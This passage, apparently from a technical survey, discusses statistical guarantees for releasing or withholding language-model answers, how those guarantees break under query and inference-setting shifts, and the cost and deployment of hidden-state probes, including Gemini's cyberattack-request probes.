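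An operator who releases or withholds single answers needs a related guarantee, that the error rate among released answers stays below a target. The simplest of Kotte's methods adds a margin to the error rate seen in calibration and requires

observed error rate + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) ≤ α,

where n is the number of released calibration answers and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With δ at 0.1, 600 released answers give a margin of 5 percentage points and 100 give 12. An operator with 100 could not certify a 10 per cent error rate this way even if every answer were right. Kotte also tried two sharper formulas. Over 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, the three methods issued 51, 72 and 80 certificates at strict targets. Kotte's scores came from token probabilities and repeated samples, not from probes, but the sample sizes matter just as much for a probe.

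Wagner certified a policy that uses hidden-state probes and releases an answer only if both the question and the answer pass their own cut-offs. The policy had to answer at most 15 per cent of unanswerable questions and release at most 50 per cent of wrong answers to answerable ones. On Llama-3.1-8B it met both limits. The test set contained only 16 right answers, of which the policy released 12 (75 per cent), compared with 5 (31 per cent) for a cut-off on answer confidence alone. The 50 per cent limit is very loose, but with about 20 wrong answers available for certification, the policy could release at most five of them and still pass. Over 100 random splits of the data, the method issued a certificate 68 times for Llama and 18 times for Gemma 2 2B.

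None of these guarantees holds once the queries change. Kotte moved cut-offs from one dataset to another where the model's error rate was above the target, and the error rate among released answers exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. A rule that adjusts the cut-off after every answer also failed in 14 of 16. As written in the preprint, however, that rule lowers the required score after an error, which lets more answers through. If the software does the same, the test is weak evidence about adaptive cut-offs in general.

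The guarantee can also fail when the queries stay the same but the operator changes how the model runs. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They varied the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its probability over options, and the quantisation, the number of bits that store each weight. They ran the models at four bits and a temperature of 0.5, with a guarantee of 90 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the sets contained the right option 90.2 per cent of the time when calibration had used the same settings. With cut-offs from the other eleven combinations of settings, they contained it 63.9 per cent of the time on average and 50.8 per cent in the worst case. On three other datasets, the averages were within about nine points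 of the matched result.

Temperature can determine whether a cut-off keeps the right answer. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, and the second option is right. Its probability rises to 0.33 at a temperature of 2 and falls to 0.20 at 0.5. A cut-off that keeps every option above 0.25 would therefore include the right answer at a temperature of 2 but not at 0.5.

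The averages are weaker evidence about the effect of quantisation, because nine of the eleven mismatched settings also differed in temperature. The paper's separate experiments on each factor do not isolate that effect either, because they hold the other factor fixed only when the model is in use, not during calibration.

The audit used the probabilities of answer options, so its figures don't carry over directly to probes. Temperature acts after the last layer and leaves the hidden states of the question unchanged, so a question probe would give the same score at any temperature. But the model might answer more or fewer of those questions correctly, which would make the old cut-off wrong. Quantisation, by contrast, changes the hidden states. It is safest to calibrate with the exact settings in use. If those vary, an operator can calibrate under each and keep the most cautious cut-off. In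 the audit this restored the guaranteed 90 per cent in nearly all cases, but made the sets larger.

### Access, cost and refitting

Only someone who runs the model, such as its developer or the host of an open-weight model, can read its hidden states. Customers of a text-only service would have to apply the probe to an open observer model, as Rathmayr and colleagues did. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, uses judge models that see only text so that its product also works with closed services. It rules out methods that regenerate the answer, which it says are often 5 to 10 times more expensive.

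A probe adds negligible computation. A linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes 4,096 multiplications, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion for each token it writes. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HALT*, point out that a small probe on the question can run in parallel with the model, so the user doesn't wait for it.

Collecting the hidden states can take more work, because software that serves large models quickly may not expose them. Goodfire had to modify an inference server to get them from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Labelling answers as correct or incorrect also takes work. For each medical task, Alkiek and colleagues trained on 10,178 questions, and every option for handling a query had to answer all of them. Software can easily mark multiple-choice answers, but an operator whose users ask open questions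 would need people or a judge model to do the marking.

Rathmayr and colleagues note that each of their probes works for only one model, layer and numerical precision, so a new model needs a new probe. To move to another model, they had to collect the hidden states again, which took less than an hour on one A100 graphics card. They also had to search for the best layer if the model family was unfamiliar. They could reuse their labels because their probes read answers that other models had already written. If an operator replaces the model that writes the answers, someone has to label the new answers.

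The operator should check the cut-off whenever the system prompt, the source documents or the users' questions change, even if the model stays the same. The check requires a random sample of answers, including withheld ones, because feedback on released answers alone can reveal a rising error rate but not whether the probe has started to withhold good answers.

### Probes on live traffic

Google DeepMind uses probes in a commercial product, but not to predict whether answers are correct. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and say that their findings informed a deployment in public versions of Gemini. These probes classify the user's request, and their labels don't depend on whether Gemini's reply would be correct.

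Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and the researchers had to change how the probe combines its scores across tokens. Their best probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The error rate fell further when they relied on the probe for very high or very low scores and sent the remaining 8 per cent of prompts to Flash, although the error bars are wide. The same arrangement would suit predicting whether an answer is correct, with a judge model or a search for sources as the second step.

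The podcast Latent Space reports that Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, runs a detector built on a model's internal activations on live traffic to stop personal data from reaching outside providers. This detector does not predict whether an answer is correct. The probes that Goodfire trained to find hallucinations in Gemma's answers do assess factual accuracy, but they are still a research result.

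No developer appears to have said publicly that it runs a correctness probe on live traffic. A developer may well do so without announcing it, since a company that hosts its own model could add one without any visible change for users.
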